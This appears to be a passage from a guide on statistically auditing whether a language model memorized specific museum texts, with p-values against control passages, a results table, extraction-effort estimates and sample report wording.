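With 999 controls, the lowest possible p-value is 0.001. Testing four passages gives four chances of a false alarm, so the auditor divides an overall limit of 1% by four and requires a p-value of at most 0.0025 for each passage. The auditor has to set the limit in advance. Software such as Meta's *PrivacyGuard* (Melis, Grange and colleagues, 2025) can repeat an analysis with different thresholds without rerunning the test, which makes it easy to choose a convenient threshold afterwards.

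| Passage | Suffix probability | Controls that score at least as high | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyage to Canberra | 0.02 | 0 | 0.001 | Evidence of memorization |
| Earlier owners | 10^−12 | 0 | 0.001 | Evidence of memorization |
| Description of the display | 10^−24 | 41 | 0.042 | No finding |
| Numbered inventory | 0.30 | 212 | 0.213 | No finding |

The inventory has the highest probability, but this is not evidence of memorization, because the model predicts many unseen inventories just as well. If the auditor had compared it with prose, the inventory would easily have passed the test for memorization.

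Next, the auditor works out whether anyone could realistically extract the two memorized passages. Someone would need 149 attempts to have a 95% chance of generating the voyage passage. For the same chance of generating the passage about earlier owners, they would need about 3 trillion attempts, which would take 95 years at a thousand attempts per second.

Finally, the auditor searches the web for other copies and finds the voyage passage in a press release. The model may have learned it from there, so the finding can't name the museum's page as the source. A defensible report would read:

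The model assigns much higher probability to two of the four passages than to comparable text published after its training cutoff. This is strong evidence that it memorized them or near-identical versions. Repeated sampling could realistically extract one of the two, given the 50 tokens that precede it. The test does not show which documents the model learned these two passages from, or whether it memorized the other two.
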